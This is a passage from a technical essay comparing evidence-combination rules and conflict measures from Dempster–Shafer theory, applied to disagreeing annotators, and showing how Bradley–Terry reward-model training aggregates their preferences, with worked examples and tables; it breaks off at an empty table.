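The two rules give the same result on Zadeh's numbers because single answers overlap only when they are identical. They differ when annotators support larger sets. If one annotator puts all her mass on {A, B} and another puts all his on {B, C}, Dubois and Prade's rule returns B and the disjunctive rule returns {A, B, C}.

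Because the disjunctive rule assumes so little, its results are very vague. If two annotators each put 0.6 on the firm email and 0.4 on the frame, the combined mass on the firm email is only 0.36, so their agreement lowers its support. If even one annotator cannot tell which email is better, all the mass moves to the frame, whatever the others thought.

### Dividing the conflict among the answers

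Florentin Smarandache and Jean Dezert wanted a result that still favours particular answers. In Smarandache and Dezert's *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, each conflicting product goes back to the answers that produced it, in proportion to the masses that the sources gave them. For two sources, the version known as PCR5 is

$$m_{\mathrm{PCR5}}(S) = m_\cap(S) + \sum_{Y \cap S = \varnothing}\left[\frac{m_1(S)^2\,m_2(Y)}{m_1(S)+m_2(Y)} + \frac{m_2(S)^2\,m_1(Y)}{m_2(S)+m_1(Y)}\right]$$

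The product of 0.9801 comes from two masses of 0.99, so meningitis and concussion each receive half of it, or 0.49005. Each product of 0.0099 comes from masses of 0.99 and 0.01, so the main diagnosis receives 99% of it, or 0.009801, and the tumour receives the remaining 0.000099. The totals are 0.49985 each for meningitis and concussion and about 0.0003 for the tumour.

PCR5's designers created it to avoid Zadeh's result, but with more than two sources it can produce equally extreme false consensus. If several sources support the same answer, PCR5 multiplies their masses to calculate that answer's share, and products of numbers below 1 shrink quickly. Suppose 99 annotators each put 0.9 on the conciliatory email and 0.1 on the frame, while one annotator puts 0.9 on the firm email and 0.1 on the frame. PCR5 then gives the firm email about 0.9.

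Martin and Christophe Osswald's variant, PCR6, adds the masses instead of multiplying them. It gives the same result as PCR5 for two sources, but it gives the lone annotator's email only about 0.01. PCR6 is therefore the better choice for applying proportional redistribution to a crowd.

Plain averaging involves no multiplication at all:

$$m_{\mathrm{avg}}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(S)$$

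The doctors' average is 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour. Averaging suits sources that each describe part of a whole, as in the circuit experiment, and an analyst can give more weight to the parts that matter more. The main drawback, as Sentz and Ferson note, is that the result does not represent conflict.

In 2000 Catherine Murphy proposed averaging the masses and then combining the average with itself by Dempster's rule, $n - 1$ times for $n$ sources. (Some later papers use her name for the average alone.) The averaging stops a single source from vetoing an answer, and the repeated combination lets agreement build up. For the two doctors, the averages are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and squaring and rescaling them gives 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0002. With many sources, however, even a slight lead in the average grows into near certainty.

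### Weakening the sources first

Discounting leaves Dempster's rule alone and changes what goes into it. If $\alpha$ is the reliability of a source, the analyst keeps that fraction of its mass and moves the rest to the frame:

$$m^{\alpha}(S) = \alpha\,m(S) \ \text{ for } S \neq \Theta, \qquad m^{\alpha}(\Theta) = 1 - \alpha\,\big(1 - m(\Theta)\big)$$

At a reliability of 0.9, the first doctor's masses are 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on the frame. The second doctor's are the same, with concussion in place of meningitis. Dempster's rule gives about 0.469 to each main diagnosis, 0.010 to the tumour and 0.053 to the frame. The conflict mass is still 0.81, and the rule discards it as before.

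An analyst can sometimes estimate reliability from a source's past errors, but preferences have no error record. When there is no such record, Martin suggests estimating each source's reliability from how much it conflicts with the others. This is sensible for finding a faulty sensor, but dangerous with annotators because it reduces a minority's influence simply for being a minority. Suppose three annotators are certain that the firm email is better and two are certain that the conciliatory one is. With a reliability of 0.9 for everyone, Dempster's rule gives the firm email 0.91. If the analyst lowers the minority's reliability to 0.5 because they disagree with most of the group, that figure rises to 0.996, and the result looks almost unanimous.

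Discounting also does nothing about reliable sources that rely on the same evidence. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, designed the cautious rule for that case. It breaks each mass function into simple pieces of evidence. Each piece supports one set $S$ and leaves a weight $w(S)$ on the frame, so a smaller weight means stronger evidence, and a weight of 1 means none. Where Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' weights for a set, the cautious rule takes the smaller one:

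$$w_{12}(S) = \min\big(w_1(S),\, w_2(S)\big)$$

The cautious rule keeps the strongest piece of evidence for each set and counts it once. If ten annotators each put 0.6 on the firm email and 0.4 on the frame, the cautious rule gives the firm email 0.6, while Dempster's rule gives it 0.9999.

The method only works if each source has some mass on the frame, so Zadeh's doctors need discounting first. When all the other mass is on single answers, Denœux's formula for the weights is

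$$w(S) = \frac{m(\Theta)}{m(S) + m(\Theta)}$$

At a reliability of 0.9, each doctor's main diagnosis has a weight of 0.101 and the tumour has a weight of 0.917, where a lower weight means stronger evidence. The doctors share only the suspicion of a tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies 0.917 by itself, while the cautious rule uses it once. After rescaling, the cautious rule gives the tumour about 0.005, half of what Dempster's rule gives it, and each main diagnosis 0.471.

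The rule's main drawback for a crowd is that it ignores how many annotators agree. If 99 equally confident annotators favour one email and one favours the other, both emails receive the same mass, because the rule allows for the possibility that all 99 had the same reason. Some mass functions also have a weight above 1, which Smets interpreted as a reason not to believe something. Denœux shows that combining such a function with a source that provides no information changes the function.

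### The results side by side

Averaging and redistribution avoid the absurd diagnosis, but their results are the same or nearly the same whether the doctors contradict each other or are both undecided. Two undecided doctors who agree completely might each give 0.495 to meningitis, 0.495 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Averaging and Murphy's method give them exactly the same result as Zadeh's doctors, since both methods depend only on the average. PCR5 and PCR6 give each main diagnosis 0.49975 for the undecided doctors and 0.49985 for Zadeh's, a difference too small to reveal that Zadeh's doctors contradicted each other.

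Yager's rule does separate the cases, putting about 0.51 on the frame for the undecided doctors and 0.9999 for the contradictory ones. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.49 on {meningitis, concussion} for the undecided doctors and 0.98 for the contradictory ones. The gaps are large, although 0.49 is a lot of apparent dispute for two doctors who gave identical opinions.

Testing for an exaggerated majority requires more than two sources, so this test uses five annotators. Three put 0.9 on the firm email, two put 0.9 on the conciliatory email, and all five put the remaining 0.1 on the frame. The table's last three columns correspond to the three forms of false consensus. The final column gives the mass on the firm email and then on the conciliatory one when the analyst combines all five annotators at once.

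| Rule | Meningitis and concussion, each | Tumour | Other mass | Does the tumour win? | Does contradiction look like indecision? | Three annotators against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 1 | None | Yes | In milder cases | 0.91, 0.09 |
| Smets | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set | Yes, after rescaling | No | 0.010, 0.001 |
| Yager | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the frame | Narrowly | No | 0.010, 0.001 |
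| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.0198 on other pairs | Only if ranked by belief | No | 0.010, 0.001 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0.0001 | As for Dubois and Prade | Only if ranked by belief | No | 0, 0 |
| PCR5 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | None | No | Yes | 0.47, 0.51 |
| PCR6 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | None | No | Yes | 0.59, 0.39 |
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.01 | None | No | Yes | 0.54, 0.36 |
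| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | None | No | Yes | 0.84, 0.16 |
| Discounting at 0.9, then Dempster | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 on the frame | No | Nearly | 0.84, 0.15 |
| Discounting at 0.9, then cautious | 0.471 | 0.005 | 0.053 on the frame | No | Nearly | 0.45, 0.45 |

In the milder cases, each doctor allows 0.01 for the other's diagnosis. Dempster's rule then gives 0.497 each to meningitis and concussion, much as it would for the undecided pair.

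No rule does well in all three columns. Only averaging and PCR6 keep roughly the 60–40 proportion, and both make the contradictory doctors look undecided. Murphy's method and discounting turn 60–40 into about 84–16, PCR5 puts the minority's email ahead, and the cautious rule produces a tie. The rules that show the doctors' contradiction (Smets, Yager, Dubois and Prade, and the disjunctive rule) assign almost no belief to either email with five annotators, so a reward model trained on their results would have very little to learn from.

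### Repetition, order and computing cost

A rule is idempotent if combining a mass function with itself leaves it unchanged. In *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*, Smarandache and Dezert test this with two sources that both give 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to the other. Dempster's rule raises the 0.7 to 0.845. Yager's rule lowers it to 0.49 and assigns 0.42 to ignorance, although the sources agree. PCR5 gives 0.784, and only averaging returns 0.7.

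The effect grows with the number of sources. If ten such annotators all gave the same opinion, Yager's rule would put about 97% of the mass on the frame, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the group was deeply divided. For the same reason, κ alone is a poor measure of disagreement.

An idempotent rule suits repeated evidence, such as Daniel's two identical X-rays, but would waste information if the sources were independent. Averaging and the cautious rule are both idempotent, but they give different results when one annotator cannot tell. If the other annotator puts 0.6 on the firm email, averaging lowers that to 0.3, while the cautious rule leaves it at 0.6. The average describes the pair of annotators better, but the cautious result is a better summary of the available reasons.

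An analyst can combine sources in any order with Dempster's rule and get the same result, but with many of its replacements the order matters. Suppose one annotator is certain of the firm email and two are certain of the conciliatory one. If the analyst uses Yager's rule to combine the first annotator with one of the others, all the mass goes to the frame, which represents complete ignorance. Adding the remaining annotator then makes the conciliatory email certain. If she instead starts with the two who agree, the conciliatory email is certain after the first step, and adding the dissenter moves all the mass to the frame.

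Dezert and Tchamova (2023), in *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy*, used a simple counterexample to show that a new rule for choosing breast cancer treatment also gives results that depend on the order of combination. The rule's designers chose that order ad hoc, and Dezert and Tchamova doubt that the results are trustworthy enough to guide therapy.

Some rules are easy to make independent of order. An average is the same in any order if the analyst stores the running total and the number of sources. Yager's rule is too if she stores the unscaled products, including κ, and moves κ to the frame only at the end. Yager calls this property quasi-associativity, as Sentz and Ferson report. The cautious rule needs no such storage, because the minimum of several weights does not depend on their order. Idempotence and independence from order are hard to combine.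 Marco Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* studies a family of conjunctive rules in which, Denœux reports, the two properties are incompatible.

Smarandache and Dezert required that a completely ignorant source not affect the result, and they believed PCR5 met this condition. In 2021, *Improvement of Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules of Combination*, by Dezert, Dezert and Smarandache, corrected that claim for both PCR5 and PCR6. If one annotator is certain of the firm email and another is certain of the conciliatory one, PCR6 gives each email half the mass. If a third annotator who cannot tell joins them, PCR6 gives a third to each email and a third to the frame, so the ignorant annotator changes the result. The corrected versions, PCR5+ and PCR6+, exclude such a source when dividing the conflicting mass, though their results still depend on order.

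The amount of computation a rule needs depends mostly on how much detail about the conflict it uses. Averaging a hundred annotators takes a hundred additions for each set. PCR6 can't treat all conflicting products the same way, and a hundred annotators with two sets each generate $2^{100}$ products, or about $10^{30}$. Martin warns that both PCR6 and Dubois and Prade's rule need a lot of memory for this reason. The number of sets also grows quickly with the number of possible answers in the frame. Three answers form only seven non-empty sets, but twenty form more than a million. Comparisons between two responses keep the frame small, but the number of products still grows exponentially with the number of annotators.

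### Are these real alternatives?

About ten years after Inagaki, and independently of him, Éric Lefèvre, Olivier Colot and Patrick Vannoorenberghe proposed a general recipe for replacing Dempster's rule. It adds a share of the conflict to each set:

$$m(S) = m_\cap(S) + \omega(S)\,\kappa, \qquad \sum_{S \subseteq \Theta} \omega(S) = 1$$

Every choice of the shares $\omega$ gives a different rule, so there are infinitely many. Haenni (2002), in *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?*, a comment on their paper, argued that they are not. As in his later reply to Zadeh, he held that the analyst should correct her description of the situation and keep Dempster's rule.

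The table gives this argument some support. With discounting, Dempster's rule produces nearly the same figures for the doctors as averaging does. An analyst could also compare the reliability of 0.9 with each doctor's record, whereas it is hard to see what evidence could settle the value of Inagaki's $k$. Even Smarandache and Dezert, who invented several alternatives, concede that "each fusion rule is more or less ad-hoc", including their own.

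They reply that the conditions under which Dempster's rule is correct rarely hold in practice, and they give an example from target tracking. A system is certain that a vehicle is a truck, but the next thousand sensor readings all indicate a car. Under Dempster's rule, the system's conclusion can never change, while PCR5 begins to respond after the first reading. Haenni's approach also handles this case, because it treats the initial certainty as the mistake. If the system had kept 0.01 of its belief mass on the frame and each reading gave 0.9 to the car and 0.1 to the truck, Dempster's rule would favour the car after three readings.

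Denœux has a better reply. He accepts that Dempster's rule has good theoretical foundations and often gives reasonable results when applied properly. But the rule needs independent evidence, and he points out that the overlap between two experts' experience is often almost impossible to describe. An analyst can't correct a model by adding a dependence she can't specify, so in such cases a rule that doesn't assume independence is a real alternative.

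Disagreement among annotators about the emails is a different problem, which neither a better model of reliability nor a better combination rule addresses. Discounting an annotator's judgment means treating it as evidence that may be worthless, but someone who prefers firm replies has not made an error. Martin notes that sources may also conflict because they are describing different things, and says that one must not combine them in that case. If each annotator is describing what she herself would like to receive, this advice applies to the whole group.

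## Measuring conflict separately from the combined result

A developer can measure disagreement separately from the combined answer, for example by averaging the annotators' masses to get the answer and then calculating how much the annotators differ. The conflict mass κ is not a reliable measure of this difference, even though most of the rules already calculate it, because it can be high when nobody disagrees. If two annotators each give the firm email 0.5 and the conciliatory email 0.5, half of the total product falls on incompatible answers, so κ is 0.5 although their opinions are identical. A third annotator with the same opinion raises κ to 0.75, and with ten in total it is 0.998.

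Martin uses the term auto-conflict for the conflict between a mass function and copies of itself. Auto-conflict never falls as the number of copies grows, and for opinions like these it approaches 1. He concludes that κ does not measure conflict between sources. *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions* (Daniel and Kratochvíl, 2021) traces this objection to work by Almond in 1995.

### Six annotators against four

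Suppose six annotators each put 0.6 on the firm email (A), four each put 0.6 on the conciliatory email (B), and all ten leave 0.4 on the frame. Multiplying the masses of the first six leaves $0.4^6$, or about 0.004, on the frame and puts the rest on A. The other four leave $0.4^4$, or about 0.026, on the frame and put the rest on B. The conflict mass is then

$$\kappa = (1-0.4^6)(1-0.4^4) \approx 0.970$$

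Dempster's rule rescales the remaining 3%, which gives a belief of about 0.86 in A and 0.13 in B. With 60 annotators for A and 40 for B, the proportions are the same, but the belief in B falls to about one in 90 million. Each additional annotator for A multiplies A's odds by about 2.5, so the result depends on the size of the lead and hardly at all on the proportions. A 51 to 49 split also has a lead of two and gives the same belief of 0.86 in A.

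κ can be higher for a unanimous group than for a divided one. It is 0.970 for the ten divided annotators, but it would be 0.994 if all ten had the same opinion, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Any threshold that flagged the divided group would flag the unanimous one too. Shafer's own measure, $-\ln(1-\kappa)$, spreads out the values near 1 but keeps them in the same order, giving 3.5 for the divided group and 5.1 for the unanimous one.

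κ can also be zero when two people want different things. Daniel and Kratochvíl give an example that works equally well with three responses. One annotator puts 0.6 on {A, B} and 0.4 on {A, C}, while another puts everything on {B, C}. Each of the first annotator's sets overlaps with {B, C}, so κ is 0. Yet A is the only response that fits all of the first annotator's evidence, and the second annotator has ruled it out. If a third annotator has the same opinion as the first, κ jumps to 0.48. Daniel and Kratochvíl call this a hidden conflict.

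### Distance, betting and inclusion

A more direct approach is to ask how far apart two mass functions are. The usual answer is a distance that Anne-Laure Jousselme and colleagues introduced:

$$d_J(m_1,m_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{X,Y \neq \varnothing} \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}\,\Delta(X)\,\Delta(Y)}, \qquad \Delta(X) = m_1(X) - m_2(X)$$

The fraction is the number of answers that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It makes "A" and "A or B" count as less different than "A" and "B". For one of the six annotators and one of the four, Δ is 0.6 on A, −0.6 on B and 0 on the frame. A and B share nothing, so only the two squared terms remain, and the distance is $\sqrt{(0.36+0.36)/2} = 0.6$. Identical opinions always have a distance of zero.

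*Conflict measure for the discounting operation on belief functions* proposed replacing κ with distance, but distance can register ignorance as conflict. If one annotator puts 0.6 on A and another cannot tell, the distance between them is 0.42, although their judgments do not contradict each other.

Weiru Liu argued in 2006 that neither κ nor a distance is enough alone, and proposed using both. Her second number is the largest difference between the two sources' betting probabilities, which are calculated, as Smets proposed, by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members. She counts two sources as conflicting only if both numbers exceed a chosen threshold. The opposed annotators have a κ of 0.36 and a betting difference of 0.6, so they count as conflicting at any threshold below 0.36. The two torn annotators have a κ of 0.5 but a betting difference of 0, so they don't. The annotator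 who cannot tell doesn't conflict with anyone who puts 0.6 on A, because the κ between them is 0.

Martin instead set out five conditions for a single measure. It should never be negative, should not depend on which source comes first, and should lie between 0 and 1. It should be zero for two identical mass functions. It should also be zero when one mass function is included in the other, and only then, which guarantees that an ignorant source conflicts with nobody. To meet these conditions he multiplied the distance by a term for inclusion:

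$$\mathrm{Conf}(m_1,m_2) = \big(1-\delta(m_1,m_2)\big)\,d_J(m_1,m_2)$$

Here δ is the degree of inclusion, which Martin defines in two ways. The strict definition is the share of all pairs, made of one set that has mass from each source, in which the first source's set lies inside the second's. The light definition is the share of the first source's sets that lie inside at least one of the second's. With both definitions, the analyst calculates the share in both directions and keeps the larger.

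Neither definition suits annotators who admit some ignorance. Every set lies inside the frame, so under the light definition the two opposed annotators are fully included in each other and have a conflict of 0. The strict definition gives them a more sensible conflict of 0.3, with a δ of 0.5, but it makes Martin's conditions contradict each other. Two identical opinions split 50–50 between A and B must have no conflict, yet under the strict definition neither includes the other, because A does not lie inside B.

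Both definitions also count sets without weighting them by mass. Two annotators who are certain of opposite answers have a conflict of 1. If each moves 0.001 of their mass to the frame, the conflict drops to 0.5 under the strict definition and to 0 under the light one.

### Conflict as an alarm

Smets meant the mass that his rule leaves on the empty set to act as an alarm. With many sources the alarm is always on. Lefèvre, Elouedi and Mercier, in *Towards an alarm for opposition conflict in a conjunctive combination*, repaired it by keeping only the part of κ that comes from opposition between sources. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two sources, their rule is

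$$m(S) = D\,m_\cap(S) + (1-D)\,m_\oplus(S)$$

where $m_\cap$ is the unscaled product and $m_\oplus$ is the result of Dempster's rule. Dempster's rule puts nothing on the empty set, so the mass there is $D\kappa$. Where κ is 1 and Dempster's rule is undefined, they set the alarm to 1.

In their first test, one source assigned a mass of 0.60 to one answer, 0.30 to another and 0.10 to the frame, and a second source assigned almost the same masses. κ was 0.363, but the alarm was only 0.004. Reversing the second source's preferences raised κ only to 0.447, but it raised the alarm to 0.13. They also combined up to 25 sources, first all in agreement and then with one opposed to the rest. Beyond about 20 sources, κ was close to 1 in both cases, so only the alarm showed that one source disagreed. Lefèvre and Elouedi developed the method further in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination*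 (2013).

However, the alarm does not correct the answer. Its two ingredients, the unscaled product and Dempster's result, have the same proportions on the non-empty sets. For the ten annotators, the alarm is 0.58, but A still has more than six times as much mass as B. A developer who rescaled the result to get a reward would get 0.86 again.

Because $D$ is the largest distance, a single dissenter can also set it for the whole group. The table below compares the alarm with a simple average of the distances between all pairs of annotators, including each annotator's zero distance from herself. In every row except the last, each annotator puts 0.6 on one email and 0.4 on the frame.

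| Group | κ | Belief in A by Dempster's rule | Alarm | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for A, 4 for B | 0.970 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 60 for A, 40 for B | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 51 for A, 49 for B | Almost 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 95 for A, 5 for B | 0.990 | Almost 1 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 10 who all give A 0.6 and B 0.4 | 0.994 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

The alarm detects that someone objects, but it barely distinguishes 5 objectors in 100 from 40 in 100. The average distance does distinguish these cases, and it is the same for 6 against 4 as for 60 against 40. Klein and Colot (2011), in *Singular sources mining using evidential conflict analysis*, argue that when a group splits into two equally confident camps, a score for how much one source contributes to the conflict should depend on the camps' proportions and not on the number of sources. They criticise Martin's averages,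 which leave out the source's distance from itself, for failing this test.

Average distance also distinguishes a divided crowd from one in which each person is torn. It is 0.5 when fifty annotators are certain of A and fifty of B, and 0 when all hundred are evenly torn between the two. The average masses are the same in both cases, and κ is 1 for the divided group and almost exactly 1 for the torn one.

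### Why no measure is standard

The next table applies the measures to five pairs of annotators. In the opposed pair, each annotator puts 0.6 on a different email and 0.4 on the frame. In the torn pair, both put 0.5 on each email. In the ignorant pair, both put everything on the frame. In the fourth pair, one annotator puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on the frame, while the other is completely ignorant. In the fifth, one is certain of A and the other puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B.

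| Measure | Opposed | Torn | Ignorant | One ignorant | Same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Jousselme's distance | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Liu's betting difference | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Martin, strict inclusion | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Martin, light inclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm (Lefèvre and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
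| Plausibility conflict (Daniel) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chaos-conflict (Li and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The deepest dispute is over the torn pair, to whom κ assigns more conflict than to the opposed pair. Destercke and Burger defend this kind of result in *Toward an axiomatic definition of conflict between belief functions*. They define conflict as the inconsistency that appears when an analyst combines the evidence, and two sources that are each inconsistent remain so even if they match. *Several shades of conflict* (Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah, 2019) sets out their conditions in full. The conditions omit Martin's requirement that identical opinions have no conflict and instead require that conflict never rise when a source becomes less precise. κ satisfies their conditions, but distances violate this last one. The distance between two annotators who are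 both certain of A is 0, and it rises to 0.71 if one of them becomes completely ignorant.

This approach allows more than one measure of conflict. Pichon and colleagues combine the result with itself repeatedly and record the conflict at each stage, which gives a series of definitions of conflict from weak to strong. In their example, the sources are a route-tracking algorithm and a human operator, and the ship they are tracking may be heading for any of four Italian ports. The sources have no conflict under the weakest definition, so an analyst could safely combine them, but she might decide not to under the strongest, where the conflict is 0.39.

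The same-side pair raises a different question, whether unequal confidence counts as conflict. In *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount*, Daniel says it does not. He rescales each source's plausibilities for the individual answers so that they sum to one. He then takes only the answers that one source rates above an equal share and the other rates below it, adds up the differences between the two sources' ratings, and halves the sum. He caps the result at κ.

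Daniel's measure gives the most sensible results in the table, but the cap makes it miss the hidden conflict described above. There, κ is 0, so his measure is also 0, although the annotators favour different responses. Daniel describes the subject as still open.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, propose a measure that deliberately combines conflict between sources with uncertainty within each source. Two annotators with identical 50–50 opinions therefore don't count as fully similar, and two completely ignorant annotators score 0.69, twice as high as the 50–50 pair. A developer would learn little from such a score about whether people disagree, but it may help in classification, where ignorance and conflict are both reasons for caution. On 16 datasets with known answers, with decision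 trees as the sources, their whole method outperformed the methods they compared it with.

*A new measure of dissimilarity between two basic belief assignments* warns that a single number can hardly capture how two mass functions differ. For annotators, it would be better to report both the average distance between people and a measure of how torn each person is. Daniel's internal conflict could serve as the second measure. It is one minus the plausibility of a person's most plausible answer, so it is 0.5 for someone torn equally between two emails and 0 for someone who is either certain or completely ignorant. Distinguishing certainty from ignorance would then require a separate measure of ignorance, which the mass on the frame provides.

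### What a dataset would have to record

All of these measures need more than one judgment per comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needs at least two judgments for each response, but notes that one of its source datasets has a single labeller for most comparisons. In another of its datasets, the "annotators" are reward models, whose disagreements may not match people's. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several annotations per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), MultiPref has four annotations for each pair of responses and HelpSteer2 has three to five.

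Repeated clicks are enough for a basic measure of conflict. If each click counts as a mass of 1 on the chosen response, the average distance is the share of annotator pairs who disagree, and κ is 0 if the group is unanimous and 1 otherwise. The theory of evidence adds nothing useful until the dataset also records how sure each annotator was.

A developer could learn more by asking the same person to judge the same pair again, or by checking whether the same people are in the minority across many comparisons. Both require knowing who made each judgment and having enough judgments from each person. MultiPref used 227 annotators, with two domain experts and two crowdworkers judging each pair. When *ResponseRank* (2025) used only part of this dataset in its experiments, it sampled annotators and kept all their judgments, because sampling individual comparisons could have left some annotators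 with only one.

Confidence is harder to find in existing data. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) recorded how strongly they preferred a response and why, but strength of preference differs from confidence, since someone can be certain that A is slightly better or suspect that it is much better. The annotators also had to choose one of the two responses. MultiPref allows ties, which make up about 26% of the annotations in the *ResponseRank* version, but a tie could mean "equally good" or "I can't tell". *ResponseRank* and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* both leave ties out.

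If annotators rank several responses, the dataset should also keep the order. Two people may choose the same three responses but rank them in opposite orders, and a measure based on unordered sets would treat this as agreement. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) separates conflict over which items belong in the list from conflict over their order.

Finally, developers would have to measure conflict before they clean the data. For each comparison, *HelpSteer2-Preference* keeps the three most similar judgments and averages and rounds them, but it excludes the comparison if those three differ by more than two points. In its example, four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, with the sign showing which response they prefer. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so it drops the comparison. This filtering raised Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of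 agreement between annotators (unrelated to the conflict mass), to 0.843. The dataset's high agreement therefore comes partly from removing outlying judgments and the comparisons on which annotators disagreed most.

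## What reward-model training does with annotators who disagree

Developers usually train a reward model by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on annotators' choices, which combines the judgments without the developers choosing a rule for doing so. For a single pair of responses, this is close to averaging the judgments, but with three or more responses it becomes a voting rule with some surprising properties.

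### One pair of responses

Suppose $n$ annotators compare responses A and B, and $k$ of them choose A. Let $d$ be A's score minus B's. The total loss over the $n$ choices is

$$L(d) = -k\log\sigma(d) - (n-k)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this function is $n\,\sigma(d) - k$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = k/n$. The best-fitting score gap is therefore

$$d = \log\frac{k}{n-k}$$

If six of ten annotators choose A over B, the gap between the two responses' scores is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and the model predicts that 60% of people would choose A. If all ten choose A, no finite gap is large enough to predict 100%, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it.

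Anyone who knows the reward gap for a single pair can work out the vote share, but not the number of annotators, since 600 votes out of 1,000 give the same gap of 0.41 as 6 out of 10. If ten annotators split evenly, the gap is 0, the same as if all ten were indifferent.

Letting annotators record ties is of limited help because the loss doesn't treat a tie as a separate outcome. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) write out the losses that several well-known RLHF projects used. One version ignores ties, and another counts a tie as half a vote for each response. If three annotators choose A, two choose B and five call it a tie, ignoring the ties gives a reward gap of 0.41, which doesn't reflect the five annotators' indifference. Splitting the ties gives 0.20, the same gap as for a group that splits 55 to 45 with no ties.

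If each click puts a mass of 1 on the chosen response, and six annotators choose A while four choose B, the average masses are 0.6 and 0.4, the same values the fitted model predicts. But an average can also include mass on the whole frame or on "equally good", and it describes each pair separately, while a reward model has to place all the responses on one scale. If A scores 0.41 above B and B scores 0.41 above C, the model must predict that 69% of people prefer A to C, even if the true figure is 50%.

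Many developers first take a majority vote among annotators and treat the remaining votes as noise, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). A six-to-four vote then produces the same label as a unanimous one.

| Votes for A | Gap from all votes, or from the vote share | Gap after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | No majority |
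| 6 of 10 | 0.41 | Grows without limit |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | Grows without limit |
| 10 of 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A majority vote hides disagreement, much as Dempster's rule does with a large group, where 60 hesitant annotators against 40 produced near certainty. But Dempster's rule takes account of the size of the lead and the annotators' confidence, and it also gives the analyst κ, whereas a majority vote uses only which side is ahead. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who are not annotators also have a legitimate interest in how developers settle conflicting labels, although a few developers usually make such choices alone.

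Developers can also replace $c$ in the loss with the vote share $k/n$, called a soft label. The best gap for the pair is the same as when training on every vote separately. Only the weighting of pairs may differ, because ten separate votes give a pair ten times the influence of a single vote. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels on the grounds that a model that outputs probabilities should also train on them, and that a distribution of votes estimates those probabilities far better than one vote.

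With few annotators, however, the vote share is unreliable. If 60% of people prefer A, three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, making the soft label 0 or 1. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared soft labels with single votes on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people labelled. They showed that drawing a new random vote for each example in each pass through the data has the same expected objective as training on the vote share. Methods that supplied single votes did better than soft labels when only a few votes per photograph were used, but there was no difference with the full distributions.

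### Ranking more than two responses

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores of a reward model trained on judgments with hidden context rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. In this setting, a response's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other responses.

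The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues present a short proof that extends the argument for one pair. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and count a response's comparison with itself as half a win. At the best fit, changing the score of $y$ slightly cannot reduce the loss, which requires

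$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side ranks responses by Borda count. The left-hand side, the total share of the vote that the model predicts for $y$, is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the theorem without the penalty on large scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues included to guarantee a solution.

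The fitted model therefore predicts each response's average share of the vote correctly, but it can be wrong about every individual pair. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly and all three responses get the same score, as they would if nobody had any preference. If the camps instead have 51% and 49% of the annotators, the scores follow the larger camp's order, which is the reverse of the smaller camp's.

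| Annotators | A over B | B over C | A over C | Fitted scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
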